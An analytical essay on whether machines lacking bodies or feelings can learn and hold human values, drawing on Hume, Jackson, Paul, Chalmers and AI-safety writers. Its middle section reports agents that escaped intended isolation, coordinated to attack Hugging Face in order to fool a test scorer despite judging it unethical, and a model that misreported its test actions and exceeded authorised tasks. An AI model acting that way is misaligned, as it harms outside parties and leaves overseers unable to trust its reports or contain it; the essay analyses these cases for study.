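A pancreas doesn't value anything, because a value is something an agent cares about. But the woman would care about her blood sugar if it fell far enough, so her body provides evidence of values she has never expressed. The machine doesn't need a body to use this evidence. Even with bodies of their own, people had to dissect corpses and run experiments to learn what their organs did, and a machine can read the results. It would also have to detect when a body's tendencies conflict with the person's wishes, as they do in someone who stores fat easily and wants to be thin.

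### Feeling as the source of concern

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man can work out that his neighbour's house is on fire and where to find a bucket, but he won't fetch the bucket unless he has some feeling about the neighbour or the fire. Hume thought that moral judgement also depends on feeling, and that we share other people's feelings through sympathy. We notice the signs of someone's distress and form an idea of it, and the idea becomes so vivid that it turns into distress of our own. A machine that had never felt distress would have nothing to form the idea from.

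This view claims that reasoning doesn't supply our ultimate aims and that passions do. Only the second claim requires feelings. Cruz notes that Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals, which Bostrom uses to warn about machines, recalls the first. Hume allowed that some passions, such as kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason. A trained machine might have something that directs its behavior as a calm passion would, but without any feeling.

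Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment suggests what a machine that learns from text might lack. Mary, a scientist, has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Similarly, a machine could read everything people have written about burns and still not know what a burn feels like. Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. David Lewis held that she acquires abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, rather than knowledge of a new fact. Jackson later gave up the argument.

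For learning other people's values, what Mary can do *before* she leaves the room matters more. She could order a red coat for a friend who loves red, and predict how disappointed the friend would be with a green one. She can do this without knowing how the colours look, as long as she knows how the friend ranks them. People who can't feel pain also judge it fairly well when others describe or show it. But Mary knows from her own life what it is like to want something and be disappointed. A machine without any experience wouldn't know this, so her success is only partial evidence that the machine could do the same.

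In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even people can't value some outcomes in advance. Under standard decision theory, a woman deciding whether to have a child should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul objects that she can't assign those values, because she doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her and parenthood may change what she cares about.

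One reply is that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on other people's reports. Suppose that, of 100 similar women who had a child, 70 rate their lives since then at 8 out of 10 and 30 rate theirs at 2. The average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If she expects to rate her life without children at 5, the reports favour having a child. A machine could do this calculation as well as she could, although it has never had a child. Both would have to assume that she resembles the women who answered.

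The harder problem is that a person's values can change. De Font-Reaulx defines what a person values by how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire, which everyone who has become one recommends. Suppose a woman finds the idea horrible now but would be delighted afterwards. A machine that followed her later judgement would turn her into a vampire, but one that followed only her present judgement might also keep her from many changes she would be right to welcome. Even if the machine had feelings of its own, it wouldn't know from them which judgement should count.

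### Aims without pleasure or pain

In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers describes beings that have aims but no feelings. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, but his are more extreme. They are conscious and can think and perceive, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They might still want to do science or help those around them. Chalmers uses them to argue that a being can matter morally without feelings, since it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan for a trivial reason. The example also suggests that a being without feelings could care about others.

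A follower of Hume could reply that wanting something partly means being disposed to feel pleased when it happens. In that case, the Vulcans don't really want anything, and using them as an example assumes what it should prove. The Vulcans are also conscious, and a language model may not be. If Vulcans are possible, a lack of feelings alone doesn't show that a machine doesn't care, but we would still need evidence that a particular machine does care.

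Rationalists hold that people can work out by reasoning what they owe to others and act on it. Immanuel Kant describes a man who has lost all sympathy through grief but still helps others because he sees that he should. In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett defended a similar view with evidence from psychology. She argued that some autistic people find it hard to read others' feelings but take morality very seriously, while psychopaths may read people well and not care. She concluded that responding to reasons matters more than empathy. But people who have trouble noticing distress can still care about it. Many autistic people feel strong concern once they know that someone is suffering, and that concern may be what makes them conscientious.

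Evidence from brain injuries supports the view that caring requires feelings. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who lost most of his emotional reactions after a brain tumour and surgery to remove it. Elliot did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning and could suggest sensible solutions to social problems. But in his own life he made repeated bad decisions and lost his job, savings and marriage. He could still represent values, but they no longer guided him reliably. The injury may have affected more than his emotions, though. Human decision-making also evolved together with feelings, so losing them could disable a person even if a machine could manage without them.

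Heylighen says that recent chatbots seem to have reached the highest levels of moral reasoning on a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. But Elliot scored well on a test based on the same scale, even though his conclusions did not reliably guide his actions, so a chatbot's score is poor evidence that its conclusions will guide what it does.

### Values that come with the text

Heylighen doesn't think a language model needs inherent values to behave well, because human writing already contains the values it needs. If someone asks a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "wrong", since that is how people write.

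Heylighen also argues that intelligence can't be separated from values in the way Bostrom supposes. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves per turn, could be played in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all and choose the best, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything. People's values help them decide what deserves attention. He thinks language models learn what is relevant and what is acceptable at the same time, from people's writing, so a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, even if human tissue would work well.

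The arithmetic rules out a machine that examines every possibility, but it doesn't rule out one that pursues a bad aim with ordinary shortcuts. A burglar's attention is as selective as anyone's, and he looks for an open window instead of considering 10⁸⁸ plans. A system can likewise conclude that money or a password would be useful without a complete list of obstacles.

Human writing also contains more wickedness than Heylighen allows. Crime novels are full of plans for murder and theft, but he considers it highly unlikely that the training texts include such plans, because authors usually write what their readers will find acceptable. When Tice and colleagues asked the model they had trained on ordinary text what an AI would do, it also often chose the bad option. Heylighen's own account suggests that this can happen because a model picks a continuation that is plausible in its context,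 and in some contexts a bad continuation is plausible. He does say that developers still need to add safeguards and train models to refuse harmful requests.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page accompanying their book, they accept that training on human writing makes concepts such as kindness more prominent in a model, but say that this doesn't help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of everything Shakespeare wrote, and correcting their typing errors. The monkeys' chances would improve enormously but still be hopeless. On this view, a model may end up with drives that are only loosely related to kindness, and most such drives would still lead to disaster in a superintelligence because very few of them amount to caring in exactly the right way.

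Training, however, repeatedly corrects a model, whereas monkeys type at random. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with very little training, so good behaviour on ordinary questions is not very hard to reach through training. The pessimistic argument concerns how a model would act in situations far from its training, which is harder to observe. A drive that merely resembles kindness could produce the same answers as kindness until the two led to different actions. Real conduct is therefore better evidence than test answers, especially when a model could gain by behaving badly.

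### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

OpenAI's agents provided such evidence by accident. On 8 July 2026, the company started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

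In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

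The investigators examined 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". The agents took part because they expected the board's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused after reasoning that another agent had uploaded malicious data.

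This is an unusually clear case of systems acting against a moral objection they could represent. But it doesn't show that the agents behaved badly because they had no bodies or feelings. People with both have joined in things they knew to be wrong, and there was no comparison group of machines with feelings.

| Explanation | What it implies about their values | What we would expect in further tests |
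| --- | --- | --- |
| The objection had no influence on them | They represented the value without holding it | They join even when there is little to gain |
| Passing the test or helping other agents outweighed it | They held the value weakly | Fewer join when the harm is greater or the gain smaller |
| They treated the attack as part of the exercise | Their conduct reveals little about how they rank real harm | Fewer join when it is obvious that the victim is real |

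The 90% figure applies only to agents on the message board. Most of those that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, so they weren't typical of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The agents' written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused their actions.

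The incident is a rough test of Cruz's argument. The agents had limited budgets, needed each other's help and shared a set of tools, so they met something like his three conditions without having bodies. They developed norms, including signals for claiming a piece of work or telling others to stop, and some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. But they cooperated only with those who could help them, and treated Hugging Face, an outsider, as a source of clues.

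Heylighen claims that such systems have no drive to survive, which fits the agents' willingness to crash their own runs. He also concludes that, without this drive, AI would have no motive to dominate people. The agents broke into another company's computers to get a good test score, which required no such motive.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done in tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it deceived testers more than earlier models had. OpenAI will keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, so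 the company seems to think that later training can correct the fault without starting again from different text. By contrast, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5.5 a "low" rating for misalignment.

None of these models has a living body, so the lack of one can't explain why OpenAI's new model behaved worse than its predecessors. Comparing companies is harder, because each tests its own models by its own standards. We would expect a low rating from a model that holds the right values, but also from one that behaves well only in the situations its developer thought to test.

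### Growing up in a simulated world

If text lacks something that lived experience supplies, developers could try to give an AI that experience. Jacob Cannell proposes this in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He wants to build brain-like AI with improved versions of the mechanisms behind empathy, altruism and love. Developers would raise the AI among other agents in closed simulated worlds, observe how it treated them, and revise the design until it behaved well. The test would be most informative once an agent had gained power over the others and no longer needed their help, a situation nobody could safely set up outside a simulation.

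An AI raised this way would have consequences and company, but it would still need something like a child's inborn drives to respond to them with concern. Instead of copying those drives, Cannell suggests having the AI aim at other agents' *empowerment*, their long-term ability to achieve whatever goals they have. A machine with this aim wouldn't have to work out all of the woman's values. It could protect her health, savings and friendships so that she could decide for herself when she got home. But someone can be healthy, rich and free to choose and still be miserable, so a machine that looked only at her options might not do much about her grief or pain.

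The simulated worlds would also have to be realistic enough to teach the AI about people and closed enough to contain it. These requirements conflict because a richer world gives the agents more to exploit. The ExploitGym agents were also supposed to work in isolation, but they found each other through a shared store of software that OpenAI had provided for installing ordinary programs. A richer world also takes more computing power. And if an agent suspected that it was being tested, its kindness in the simulation would be weaker evidence of how it would behave outside.
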